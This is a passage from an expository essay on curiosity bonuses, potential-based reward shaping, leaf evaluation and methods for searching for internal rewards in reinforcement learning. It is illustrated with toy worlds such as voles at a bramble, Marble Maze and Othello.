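| 10 berries (20%) or none | 0.9 | 7.1, goes | 6, goes | 6, goes |
| 10 berries (20%) or none | 0.5 | 3.3, stays | 6, goes | 6, goes |
| 4 berries (50%) or none | 0.9 | 3.6, stays | 4, stays | 6, goes |
| 2 berries for certain | 0.9 | 2, stays | 2, stays | 6, goes |

The count-based bonus sends the vole through the gap even when the vole knows what is there. The variance-based bonus avoids that mistake but doesn't account for how long the vole will have to use what it learns. A vole with γ at 0.5 cares little about later days and should stay at the bramble. No single weight is right for both voles, because the weight must be above 0.75 when γ is 0.9 and below 0.75 when γ is 0.5. In the third row, a weight above 1.5 would send the vole to look for 4 berries when it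 already has 5.

A designer can fix the first problem by tuning the weight to the agent's situation, as Sorg and colleagues did. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) shows that when payoffs follow a bell curve, the Gittins index depends only on the average, the variance and the number of rounds left. In that case, variance is the right measure of uncertainty, as long as the bonus also accounts for the time left. The index generally loses its guarantee in worlds where actions change the agent's state, although *The Gittins Index* (2025) reports that it still gives strong policies in several harder problems.

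Lidayan and colleagues approach the question from the other side and ask which bonuses would do no harm to an agent that already plans perfectly. They prove that a bonus is certain to leave Bayes-optimal behaviour unchanged if, and only if, it has the form

F = γφ(h′) − φ(h)

Here h and h′ are the agent's histories before and after the step, and φ, the *potential*, is any function that scores histories. This extends ordinary potential-based shaping, in which φ depends only on the physical state. Because φ can depend on everything the agent has seen, it can reward knowledge.

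The second vole in the table shows why the form of the bonus matters. With γ at 0.5, always going to the bramble is worth 10 and looking first is worth 8, so a Bayes-optimal vole keeps going to the bramble. If the designer adds the variance-based bonus of 4, looking is worth 12, so the vole looks and gets less food. The bonus makes it count the value of the information twice, because its planning already included that value. Now suppose the bonus is instead calculated from φ, which is 0 before the vole has looked and 4 afterwards. Looking earns 0.5 × 4 − 0 = 2 on the first day, but every later day brings 0.5 × 4 − 4 = −2. The discounted later penalties add up to 2 and cancel the first day's bonus, so looking is still worth 8 and the vole keeps going to the bramble. A vole that plans only one day ahead would count the first day's bonus but not the later penalties, so the same bonus could still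 change its behaviour.

If the potential φ is the Bayes-optimal value of each history, an agent that looks one step ahead will choose as a Bayes-optimal agent would. But calculating that potential requires solving the intractable planning problem, so in practice φ is the designer's guess about which knowledge is useful.

The guess need not favour exploring. Lidayan and colleagues trained a neural network to play short games of ten pulls on two levers, one giving a reward 10% of the time and the other 90%. Early in training, the network switched levers too much. A potential that grew with each pull of whichever lever gave a reward first made the network explore less and learn to play well sooner. When the researchers used the same count as a plain bonus, the network never learned the best strategy, because it stuck with the first lever to give a reward even when that was the worse one. Limited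 learners can overvalue information as well as undervalue it, and this network needed to explore less.

Many bonuses also do no lasting harm because they fade. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses a bonus for *information gain*, the amount by which an observation changes the agent's beliefs. Under certain conditions, this bonus shrinks to zero as the agent learns, and the agent's values converge to those of the original task. This limits how long curiosity can distract the agent, but the bonus may still do more harm than good in the meantime.

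Some bonuses lead the agent to learn less than it could. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that will ring once or never. At the start, the agent can either find out whether the alarm will ring, after which the machine's display goes dark, or keep the display, which shows random digits and colours. The agent already knows how the display works, so watching it reveals nothing about the world. Rewards for surprising observations lead the agent to choose the display, and so does a count-based reward over any period of 64 steps or more. A reward for information gain leads the agent to find out about the alarm, as long as the agent discounts later rewards or has a fixed deadline.

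Viteri and colleagues also compare two ways to learn the results of four coin tosses. One reveals all four at once, and the other reveals only three, one at a time. Information gain is higher for learning all four, but two other measures of how far beliefs move are higher for learning three, because several small changes can add up to more than one large change. The variance-based bonus has the same flaw. With β_T at 1 and no discounting, it is √(15/16), or about 0.97, for seeing all four tosses at once, and 3 × √(1/2), or about 2.12, for seeing three separately.

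Viteri and colleagues prove that when an agent assigns some probability to each of a finite number of environments, a policy that learns strictly more always has higher total undiscounted information gain. But an agent with this reward would also keep locating pits after finding the wumpus, because the reward counts information about their positions whether or not it is useful for the task.

A designer can also correct for frozen beliefs without changing the reward. *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions* (2012) proposes adding imaginary observations of whichever outcome is best for the agent, then planning with frozen beliefs. If an action has led to food on one of four tries and the designer adds four imaginary successes, the agent plans as if the chance were five in eight. The agent explores unfamiliar places because it overestimates their value, while food remains its only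 reward. *A Greedy Approximation of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Probably Optimistic Transition Model* reports that this method works over a wider range of settings than Kolter and Ng's bonus. An agent that ignores what it will learn needs some other reason to explore, which either optimistic beliefs or a curiosity bonus can provide.

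## Could better value estimates do the same work?

Chess programmers had a remedy for shallow planning long before anyone proposed changing the reward. A program that looks only a few moves ahead seldom finds checkmate, so a reward for winning usually doesn't help it choose between moves. In 1950 Claude Shannon described programs that score the positions where their search stops, for example by counting the pieces on each side. If such an estimate can do everything that a novelty bonus does, then limited planning alone does not explain why an agent should be curious for its own sake.

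### Scoring the end of a plan

An agent's possible plans branch like a tree, and the states where planning stops are its leaves. *Leaf evaluation* adds an estimate of the future to the return of each plan:

estimated return = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹·r_H + γᴴ·L(s_H)

Here H is the planning depth, s_H is the last state in the plan, and L is the estimated return from that state on. The ideal L is the true value function, which gives the return of an agent that acts optimally from there.

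In the row of five cells, with γ at 0.99, the true values of the first four cells are about 0.970, 0.980, 0.990 and 1. An agent in the first cell with a planning depth of 1 cannot predict the food, but with these values a step to the right is worth 0.99 × 0.980 = 0.970 and a bump into the wall is worth 0.99 × 0.970 = 0.961. The agent moves right from every cell and reaches the food in 4 steps, as does the agent with the bonus for new cells.

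The true value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted true value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. An agent that plans one step ahead and uses the true value function at the leaves of its search tree calculates this exactly, provided its model is accurate and it considers every outcome. Each further step of planning repeats the calculation, so the agent acts optimally at any depth above 0. Sorg concludes that no internal reward can do better for an agent whose only limitation is shallow planning.

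This changes how much the experiment with the visible worm can show. Once that agent's model was accurate, the true value function would have let it eat worms at the best possible rate at every planning depth where the bonus helped. Accurate values can also replace deeper planning to gather information. Lidayan and colleagues showed that an agent with Bayes-optimal values needs only one step of planning, and such an agent would seek information only as a means to more reward.

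The true value function is hard to obtain because it already contains the solution to the problem. *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that access to it makes the remaining task trivial. Designers therefore have to use approximations. However, the best internal reward is also hard to find, so this difficulty doesn't by itself favour changing the reward.

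### Potential-based shaping

A designer can also put a value estimate into the reward, but careless versions of this go wrong. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles near the start.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a smaller example. Four places lead to a goal worth 100, and each step that doesn't reach the goal has a reward of −1. If the designer adds 3 for each step forward, the agent gains 2 by stepping forward and loses 1 by stepping back. Without discounting, it can earn more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for each step back fixes this, because the agent then loses 2 each time it goes back and forth, as it did before the designer added anything.

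Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised this remedy. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential-based shaping*, which lowers the true value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that a designer who knows nothing about the environment must use this form to guarantee that the optimal behaviour doesn't change. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace a similar result to Porteus in 1975.

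Shaping and leaf evaluation turn out to be the same repair. Over a plan of H steps, the added rewards come to:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴴ⁻¹[γΦ(s_H) − Φ(s_H₋₁)] = γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This leaves the leaf evaluation with L = Φ, minus the potential of the agent's current state. That potential is the same for every plan, so it can't affect the agent's choice. Sorg, Singh and Lewis prove this equivalence in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*. They add that an approximate planner could in principle treat the two differently, though the planners in their experiments do not.

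The chess program's reward for capturing a queen can therefore act as a value estimate. This happens if the program loses the same amount when its own queen is captured, and the designer treats the other pieces the same way. Without discounting, the rewards along a plan then add up to the change in the piece count, so the program would choose the same moves if it just counted the pieces at the end of each plan.

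Shaping can reduce the planning depth an agent needs without changing the best behaviour. When the potentials in the row of cells equal the true values, the shaped reward is exactly 0 for every step to the right, about -0.01 for bumping into the first wall, and about -0.02 for stepping back. An agent with a planning depth of 1 can therefore identify the best action.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

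For an agent that uses Q-learning instead of planning, shaping amounts to a choice of starting estimates. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two learners. One receives the shaping reward. The other does not, but its estimate for every action in state s starts higher by Φ(s). Suppose both take action a in state s, receive reward r and arrive in s′. The first learner corrects its estimate in proportion to:

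r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

The second learner's estimates are higher by Φ(s′) in the new state and by Φ(s) in the old one, so its correction is the same as the first learner's. After identical experience, their estimates still differ by Φ(s) in every state s. This difference is the same for all actions in a state, so the two learners behave identically if they choose actions by comparing their estimates.

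This accounts for part of the gain in the boxes and fishing experiments, where the researchers tuned a constant added to every reward. Adding a constant c is the same as shaping with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. With γ at 0.99, a penalty of 0.01 on every step has the same effect as starting every value estimate at 1 instead of 0. So the agents in those experiments could have gotten the benefit of optimism without a new reward.

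The reward for opening boxes, by contrast, kept the agent practising in the late-food condition long after experience would have corrected any optimistic starting estimate. Shaping could not have done this, because it gives an agent no net reward for repeating the same loop.

Wiewiora also warns that a bad potential can make learning much slower. If the starting estimates are too low, the time it takes to first find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. It grows only polynomially if the estimates are optimistic and the world has no randomness. Shaping has a modest effect on another measure, the most reward an agent may have to forgo while travelling from one state to another. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) proves that under mild conditions shaping can at most halve or double this amount.

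### What a value estimate cannot express

Suppose a vole can reach the bramble from its burrow in two steps, either through long grass or along a wall, and neither route brings any reward on the way. Leaf evaluation adds γ²L(bramble) to both plans, and shaping adds γ²Φ(bramble) − Φ(burrow) to both. The plans stay tied whatever values the designer chooses for L and Φ, but a plain bonus of 0.1 for entering the long grass would break the tie. Sorg and colleagues use a two-path argument like this to prove that rewards in general can express all the preferences that shaping can, plus others.

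The extra preferences don't help a planner that evaluates every plan correctly, since the two routes are equally good. The preferences become useful when the planner misjudges what happens along the way. Planners usually do this in large problems because they can't consider every outcome.

*Sparse Sampling*, which Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng proposed in 1999, samples only a few outcomes for each action. The samples may be unrepresentative, and choosing the highest of several noisy estimates adds an upward bias. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, but each estimate is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The higher of the two estimates is 1 three times out of four, so the planner's estimate for its best action averages 0.5 instead of 0. This happens at every step of the plan, so deeper planning compounds the error.

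*UCT*, a method from 2006, simulates whole futures and averages their returns. It tries each action at least once, and these early trials distort the average. Suppose one action in a cell leads to a goal worth 1 and the other three lead into pits worth 0. After one trial of each, the average return from that cell is 0.25, although an agent that chose well would get 1. The error shrinks as UCT simulates more futures, but a limited agent's planning time restricts how many it can simulate.

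Even a perfectly accurate value estimate at the end of a plan does not correct mistakes in the middle, but a general reward can, because it can raise or lower the value of any individual step.

### Marble Maze

Sorg and colleagues tested this in *Marble Maze*, a five-by-five grid with eight pits. The agent starts in one corner and earns 1 for reaching the opposite corner. It returns to the start after reaching that corner or falling into a pit. Each move has a 20% chance of sending the agent sideways, and each trial uses a new maze. The researchers compared general rewards with evaluation functions, tuning both with a gradient method that adjusts their parameters while the agent acts. They also tried the true value function and evaluation functions that the agent learned from the designer's reward in the ordinary way.

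The first agent used Sparse Sampling with two outcomes for each action. At every depth from 1 to 4, it did better with the tuned general rewards than with the tuned or learned evaluation functions, and came close to optimal performance. With the true value function, it did better at depth 1 than at depth 3. Once the agent has good estimates of the future, planning further ahead gains little and adds sampling errors.

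The second agent used UCT with 100 simulated futures, in mazes where moves never failed, so the only errors in its plans came from UCT's early trials. General rewards again brought it close to optimal performance at all depths tested, up to 15. The evaluation functions helped less at a depth of 15 than at 5, where a tuned evaluation function beat the true value function. The most accurate estimate therefore isn't always the best for a planner that makes mistakes.

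The comparison favoured the rewards in two ways. In the Sparse Sampling test, the tuned evaluation functions did worse than the learned ones, although both came from the same set of possible functions. The tuning had therefore evidently missed the best function in the set, and using that function might have narrowed the gap with the rewards. The general reward also had a separate number for every combination of state, action and next state. About 200 of these numbers could matter, compared with 25 for an evaluation function, and a reward that detailed can encode much of the solution.

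### Othello

Sorg's later test with the board game Othello removed the second advantage. Othello has about 10²⁸ positions, too many for a table, so both approaches used 64 weights, one for each square. A position's score was the total weight of the agent's squares minus the total weight of its opponent's. The shaping reward was the change in this score from one position to the next, which is equivalent to scoring only the last position in a plan. The general reward was the score itself, counted at every position in the plan.

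Each agent simulated 100 futures before each move. It played an opponent that planned the same way and to the same depth, but had only the reward for winning. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Sorg tried tuned evaluation functions, some that the agent learned while playing this opponent, and one learned from a million games of self-play.

| Planning depth in moves | Share of a typical game | General reward compared with evaluation functions |
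|---|---|---|
| 2 | One move by each player | No advantage |
| 16 | About a quarter | Better than all of them |
| 32 | About half | No significant difference from the best one found |

The result at a depth of 2 fits the theory, because such short plans leave little room for errors along the way. At a depth of 16, the general reward had a clear advantage. It also produced a stronger player overall, averaging about 0.94 against the depth-2 opponent, compared with 0.88 for the depth-2 agent that used the evaluation function from self-play.

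At a depth of 32, the general reward finished ahead after 50,000 games, but only because the learned evaluation function had deteriorated. That function had performed best after about 15,000 games, when it matched the best reward. Sorg suggests that 100 simulated futures are too few for such long plans, and that the errors overwhelmed both approaches. He expects the advantage to return with more futures, but reports no test of this.

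These experiments therefore support only the claim that rewards can help more than value estimates when a planner makes errors in the middle of its plans, provided that the errors are neither negligible nor overwhelming. They offer no direct evidence for curiosity, because the rewards depended on positions in a maze or squares on a board, and none favoured novelty.

### When the food moves

Sorg argues that rewards carry over to new environments better than policies do, which is also a reason to prefer rewards to value functions. A value function learned in one environment reflects where things were in that environment, so the agent may have to relearn it elsewhere.

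The row of five cells shows the strength and limits of this argument. Suppose the agent starts in the middle cell with a planning depth of 1. The food is initially in the fifth cell and later moves to the first, and the agent's map shows the change. The table gives the average number of steps to reach the food.

| What helps the agent | Food in the fifth cell | Food moved to the first cell |
|---|---|---|
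| Nothing | 7 | 7 |
| Bonus of 0.1 for new cells | 6 | 6 |
| True values for food in the fifth cell | 2 | Never arrives |
| Values calculated from the distance to the food | 2 | 2 |

With the old values, the agent first moves right to the fourth cell, which used to be next to the food. Its estimate for the fifth cell is 0, because the trip used to end there, so it steps back to the middle cell. It then moves back and forth between the middle and fourth cells forever. An agent that kept correcting its estimates would eventually leave this loop, but only by learning new values.

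The bonus carries over perfectly, but it saves just one step. Half the time, the agent sets off in the right direction and needs 2 steps. Otherwise it walks to the wrong end, where nothing nearby is new, and wanders at random until it gets back to the middle. That trip takes 10 steps on average.

The last row of the table shows that a value estimate can carry over too. A cell at distance d from the food has a value of 0.99ᵈ⁻¹, wherever the food is, and the agent can work this out from its map. Ng and colleagues built a similar potential for a grid where 80% of moves succeed, estimating the remaining number of steps as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* (2021) takes the idea further with general-purpose rules that estimate the distance to the goal in a new problem from the problem's description. Sorg describes work from 2006 in which George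 Konidaris and Barto had an agent learn a value function from features that a series of tasks shared, then use it as a potential in later tasks. A rule for calculating values may not have to be relearned for each task, unlike a table of values for particular places.

But the distance rule works only if the agent knows where the food is. Suppose the food is equally likely to be at either end, and the agent can't tell which until it gets there. If it has no bonus and makes no prediction about the food, it wanders at random and needs 14 steps on average. With the bonus it needs 6, and the best possible search takes 4. The bonus now saves 8 steps instead of 1. The novelty bonus helps most here when the agent lacks the information a better estimate would need, as it did when it couldn't see the worm.

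Even then, the preference for new places doesn't have to be part of the reward. The estimate at the end of each plan can instead be 0.1 times the number of different cells the agent has visited. With a planning depth of 1, this agent makes the same choices as the agent with the bonus, whether or not it can see the food, and the estimate carries over just as well. By the telescoping sum, the estimate is equivalent to a history-based shaping reward of the kind Lidayan and colleagues studied, so unlike a plain novelty bonus, it would not harm a perfect planner. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) develops ways to convert existing curiosity bonuses into a potential-based form for this reason.

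An animal could likewise be born with a high estimate of what unfamiliar places will lead to, instead of a reward for entering them. If experience could revise that estimate, exploring should become less appealing after many fruitless trips, whereas a fixed reward would keep it appealing. Barto's point that animals keep exploring even when it is no longer paired with food counts against an estimate that wears off, but doesn't rule out a fixed rule that assigns a higher value to having seen more. Defenders of the curiosity hypothesis therefore need to explain why evolution would have put the preference for exploring in the reward, and shallow planning alone is not enough to explain it.

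## How are good internal rewards found?

A designer has to find a preference for exploring that works, whether it is part of the reward or of a value estimate. The outer search over rewards takes a lot of computation because scoring each candidate requires an inner search, in which an agent learns for a whole lifetime. The designer usually has to repeat this several times for each reward because chance affects the result.

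The computation required grows quickly as numbers are added to the reward. Sorg's search for the fishing agent covered 59,319 rewards, each defined by only three numbers. Running one life of 50,000 steps for each reward takes about three billion steps. A fourth number with 39 possible values would multiply that total by 39. This method can't search for the 324-number reward that Sorg used in the corridors, because even two possible values for each number would give more than 10⁹⁷ candidates.

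### Evolution and the first gradients

Singh and colleagues tried every reward on a fixed list, both for the boxes and for the world with food and water. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) instead used *genetic programming*, which keeps a population of small programs that each compute a reward, and breeds new programs from those whose agents score best. In the world with food and water, this method found a better reward than the exhaustive search had, partly because it could use any number, not just those on a list. Progress slowed relatively little when Niekum gave the programs up to four irrelevant inputs that were only random numbers.

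But each life in an evolutionary search still reveals only how good the reward was, with no information about which change would improve it. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, got more information from each life by working backwards through every update the agent had made and calculating how each number in the reward had affected the final score. This gives a *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the reward raises the score fastest. In the world with food and water, their method found a reward almost as good as the one from exhaustive search, in minutes instead of hours.

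Dabney and Barto's method fails when an agent earns none of the designer's reward in its whole life, because there is then no score to trace back. In such cases, they changed the reward at random and tried again.

They also tested a common first idea, using the true value function as the reward. This did no better than random penalties. The agent found a loop of states with positive values and stayed there instead of going to the goal. When they used the *change* in value as a shaping reward, the agent did very well, as the theory of potential-based shaping predicts.

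### Adjusting the reward during one life

Sorg, Singh and Lewis removed the need for separate lives with *policy gradient for reward design*, which Sorg later used in Marble Maze and Othello. Because a planner turns a reward into behaviour by a fixed procedure, the weights in the reward determine the agent's policy. A designer can therefore adjust those weights with the same methods that adjust a policy directly.

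The agent has to choose its actions with some randomness, so that a small change in a weight produces a small change in behaviour. It takes action a with probability

μ(a) = exp(τQ(a)) / Σ exp(τQ(b))

where Q(a) is the planned return, the sum runs over all the actions, and τ sets how strongly the agent favours the best one. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as food and new cells. Let f(a) be the discounted total of each feature that the agent expects if it takes action a and then follows its best plan. The planner can calculate f along with Q. After each action, the method makes two updates:

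z ← ξz + τ[ f(a) − Σ μ(b)·f(b) ]

w ← w + α·r·z

The *trace* z records which features the agent's recent choices favoured, and ξ sets how fast that record fades. When the agent earns some of the designer's reward, r, the weights w move in the direction of the trace by an amount that depends on the learning rate α.

Suppose an agent in the row of five cells has a planning depth of 1, a weight of 1 on food and 0 on new cells, with τ = 1, ξ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. It has just reached the second cell, and the trace starts at 0. Only the step to the right leads to a new cell, and the agent is equally likely to go either way, so going right adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the trace for new cells. Going right again brings the trace to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.95. From the fourth cell, the agent can predict the food and goes right 73% of the time, so this step adds only 0.27. The trace is now about 1.12, and eating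 raises the weight on new cells from 0 to 0.11. If the agent had first stepped back to the first cell and returned, the weight would have risen only to 0.08. The bonus for new cells therefore grows without anyone telling the agent that they are useful, and it grows more after quick trips than after slow ones.

Each step takes about as much computation as the agent's ordinary planning multiplied by the number of weights. This made the reward with 324 numbers practical, and with a correct model the search took only about 5,000 steps. Sorg also proves that, under certain conditions, the weights settle at a point where small changes no longer help. This is usually a local optimum, so a very different reward might still be better.

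Sorg had to tune the search for each planning depth, choosing the learning rate and the fading rate after trying many values. He also had to change the starting reward. When he gave agents the false map of the corridors and started from the designer's reward, they explored too poorly to learn how to improve that reward, so he started from small random weights instead.

### Rewards for neural networks

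These planning agents kept the same planner and changed only their rewards. In a neural network that learns from experience, the policy changes too, so the effect of a reward is less direct. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, trained two networks together. One held the policy, with adjustable numbers θ, and the other held an internal reward, with adjustable numbers η. The policy learned from the game score plus the internal reward. The reward network learned from the game score alone, through the chain rule:

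effect of η on the score = (effect of θ′ on the score) × (effect of η on θ′)

Here θ′ is the policy after one update. Suppose a vole leans neither way at the fork, and θ is its leaning towards the gap. It tries the gap, receives reward r from the designer and η from its internal reward, and its leaning becomes θ′ = θ + α(r + η) × 0.5. Raising η by 0.1 would have raised θ′ by 0.05α. The method raises η if leaning towards the gap earns more berries, and lowers η otherwise. A gradient calculated through a learning step in this way is called a *meta-gradient*.

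Agents with the learned reward scored higher than ordinary agents in all 15 Atari games tested, and by more than ten percent in nine. However, Zheng and colleagues tried 24 combinations of settings for the learned reward in each game and reported the best, while the ordinary agents kept their default settings, so some of the gain may come from tuning. The cleaner test used five simulated bodies that had to learn to move. The designer's reward arrived only every 20 steps, and the method was not tuned for each body. The learned reward helped in four cases and hurt in the fifth, a four-legged "ant". In most of these tasks, a policy trained on the learned reward alone did about as well as one also trained on the designer's reward.

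In the Atari games, the learned rewards varied with the situation and did not simply favour certain actions. But the reward network, like the one Guo and colleagues trained, received only the last four screens, so it could not reward long-term novelty.

### Did curiosity emerge?

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, by Zheng, Oh, Singh and others, removed this restriction. Its reward network had a memory and received the agent's whole history. In each life, a new agent with a random policy attempted a task many times, and only the reward network carried over to the next life. The agent learned from the internal reward alone. Tracing the reward's effects through a whole life would have taken too much computation, so the researchers traced them through only five policy updates and used a second network to estimate the designer's reward over the rest of the life.

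| World | What the agent faces | What the learned reward encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | One hidden goal, in a new place each life | Visiting new cells until the agent finds the goal, then returning to it |
| Random ABC | Three objects whose worth changes between lives | Trying A and C, then choosing the better one; avoiding B |
| Key-Box | The same three prizes in boxes that need a key | Fetching the key, which is worth nothing in itself |
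| Non-stationary ABC | A and C swap their worth every 250 attempts | Becoming less committed to the better object shortly before the swap |

Curiosity emerged even though nobody had supplied novelty as a feature. In Empty Rooms, new agents learned faster with the learned reward than with the designer's reward plus a count-based bonus. Two hand-designed bonuses, one for rarely visited states and one for poorly predicted ones, kept drawing the agent away from the goal after it had found it. The learned reward stopped encouraging exploration once the agent found the goal, because every lifetime in its training had contained only one goal.

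Random ABC shows how closely such a reward can follow the value of information. Object A is worth between −1 and 1, and C between 0 and 0.5, with every value equally likely. On average A is worth 0 and C is worth 0.25, so an agent that ignored what it might learn would always choose C and could expect 12.5 over 50 attempts. An agent that tries A and C once each and then keeps to the better one can expect about 0.40 on each of the other 48 attempts, or about 19 in total. The learned reward made agents explore in almost this way. It also discouraged them from trying B, which is never worth more than 0, so learning its exact value is useless. A general bonus for uncertainty would have favoured trying B as well.

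These results support only part of the curiosity hypothesis. The reward made up for slow learning and poor memory, not for a shallow search, since the agents did not plan at all. The policy could retain what it had found between attempts only by gradually changing its weights, but the reward network had a memory and could guide it. The researchers had also hidden the goal at random anywhere in the rooms, which made visiting new cells a good strategy.

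RL², which gives the memory to the policy and trains that policy across many lives, also produced this behaviour. It collected more of the designer's reward than the learned internal reward did, partly because RL² agents already knew how to move around, whereas agents with the learned reward had to learn this from scratch.

The reward worked better than the policies from RL² when the agent changed. After the researchers swapped left with right and up with down, those policies did badly, but new agents could still learn from the old reward because it depended on what happened, not on which action caused it. The reward also helped agents that had four extra diagonal moves, and agents that used Q-learning, although it came from training a different kind of learner.

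### Learning rules and rewards written as code

More recent searches often go beyond the reward. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), again including Singh, learned the update rule itself, the part of the agent that turns experience into changes in its policy. The learned rule matched or outperformed human-designed rules on three standard sets of games (Atari, Procgen and Crafter). It makes predictions that no designer specified, and Oh and colleagues found that some of these anticipate large rewards or moments when the agent will be undecided about what to do. A learned update rule can in principle do much of what an internal reward does, because both affect the policy by changing how it is learned.

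An earlier rule, from *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), was trained only on toy worlds but still worked reasonably well on Atari games. However, *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) notes that learned algorithms often transfer poorly, and compares ways of training them partly for this reason. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) applies the 2025 rule to worlds where several agents learn at once, so each agent's partners keep changing. In a simulated flock, this mutual adaptation helped guide the rule through a complicated task.

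Another group of methods has a language model write the reward as a short program. The computer trains an agent with each program, scores the result by the designer's measure, and returns the best programs to the language model for revision. This is genetic programming with a much better source of variations. *R²E* (2026) has the model write 16 candidates in each of five rounds and keeps the best five found so far. That makes 80 candidates, compared with about 54,000 in the search for the boxes. Fewer candidates are enough because the language model starts with a lot of information about what kinds of reward tend to work.

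The same knowledge can narrow the search. *R²E* uses a setting that makes the model's output more varied, to stop it from settling too early on conventional code. *EvoNav* (2026), which searches for rewards for robots moving among people, starts from a conventional reward with a bonus for arriving, a penalty for colliding and a term for the distance to the goal. Its programs calculate a reward from the current state alone, so they cannot reward a robot for reaching somewhere new unless that state includes a record of where it has been. Programs in *R²E* can keep such a record. Success with these methods is good evidence that a reward different from the designer's can help, but weak evidence about whether curiosity does.

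Searching only over rewards may also be too narrow. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier systems of this kind assume the agent already observes everything it needs, and instead searches for the observations and the reward together. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the policy's architecture fixed and has the language model rewrite the whole learning rule. Gradients can't be used there because a program cannot change by an arbitrarily small amount.

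### Rewards that fit only one agent

Most designers still search by hand. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts, and 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. Their experiments with Q-learning had shown that a good reward for one agent can be a bad one for another. To see whether this matters in practice, they gave 30 experts an hour to train an agent in a version of the world with food and water, letting them choose the reward, the learning algorithm and its settings.

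Booth and colleagues then used three standard algorithms to test every reward that an expert had tried. They called the final choice overfitted if one of the expert's discarded rewards did much better with at least one of these algorithms. By this measure, 15 of the 22 experts they could assess had overfitted. One had tried a reward that led to about 138,000 steps without hunger under one of the algorithms, then submitted another that led to about 1,000.

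This measure is harsh, because the experts only had to make their reward work with their own algorithm. Since the optimal reward depends on the agent, fitting a reward closely to one agent is a mistake only when the designer later changes the agent, or when researchers use that reward to compare the algorithm with others. Booth and colleagues are particularly concerned about such comparisons. If a researcher removes part of an algorithm and performance drops, the cause may be that the reward no longer fits.

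The second, more troubling finding is that 16 of the 30 experts submitted a reward that failed to encode the task in at least one arrangement of food and water. In such an arrangement, an agent that maximised the reward perfectly would not have done what the designer wanted. One expert gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but fed, and 1 for being neither. This ranks the states sensibly, but an agent maximises the reward by standing at the water and drinking for ever. It then earns 0.3 at every step, whereas if it leaves to eat, it soon gets thirsty and loses 1 at every step on the way back. Most experts chose their numbers by asking how good each state was, and fewer than a third mentioned how the rewards would add up.

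A limited agent may do well with a reward that would mislead a perfect one, as Sorg's fishing agent did when its reward penalized eating fish. But these experts had not misaligned their rewards on purpose, and 97% of them added to the designer's reward even though they had little need to change it, since every available algorithm could learn from it as it was.

The study covers a single small world in which the designer's measure is known exactly. Its results do not necessarily contradict the finding that the learned reward carried over from one kind of learner to another, because that reward only had to help the new learner, while Booth and colleagues tested whether the ranking of rewards stayed the same. A search can also guard against overfitting by scoring each reward with many agents and many worlds, which an expert cannot do in an hour. Automated methods often fix the reward before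 tuning the agent's other settings, so Booth and colleagues suggest searching for both together.

### When is the search worth its cost?

The effort used to search for a reward could instead go toward other improvements, such as a longer training run or a deeper planner. Bratman and colleagues found that adjusting the reward worked better than the alternatives only when the agent had very little time for each decision. Learning the reward in Empty Rooms took far more effort. The researchers updated it 200,000 times, using 64 lives in parallel, for a total of roughly half a billion steps. A single life lasts at most 20,000 steps. If the reward saved each later agent half its life, it would take about 50,000 agents to save as many steps as the search used.

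Human knowledge can greatly reduce the work of finding a good reward. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a team of agents to play the video game Dota 2. Experts on the game chose a weighted mix of reward signals at the start and changed it only a few times. An agent rewarded only for winning and penalised only for losing learned about ten times more slowly. For the board game Go, by contrast, Google DeepMind based the reward only on winning or losing and put its effort into a deep search of possible moves. Go has exact rules that a program can use to look ahead, so improving the planner is a practical alternative.

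*Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) argues that a search is especially useful when agents face many different environments, when the environment changes during their lives, and when their lives are short. In an environment that stayed the same, the evolved rewards did only slightly better than the ordinary one, so a designer running a single agent there, with plenty of time to learn, has little reason to search. Searching makes more sense for a designer who expects to run thousands of short-lived agents, because they can all use the reward it finds. If the agents' bodies or learning methods differ, a reward is more likely to suit them all than a finished policy.

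## Why would evolution reward curiosity directly?

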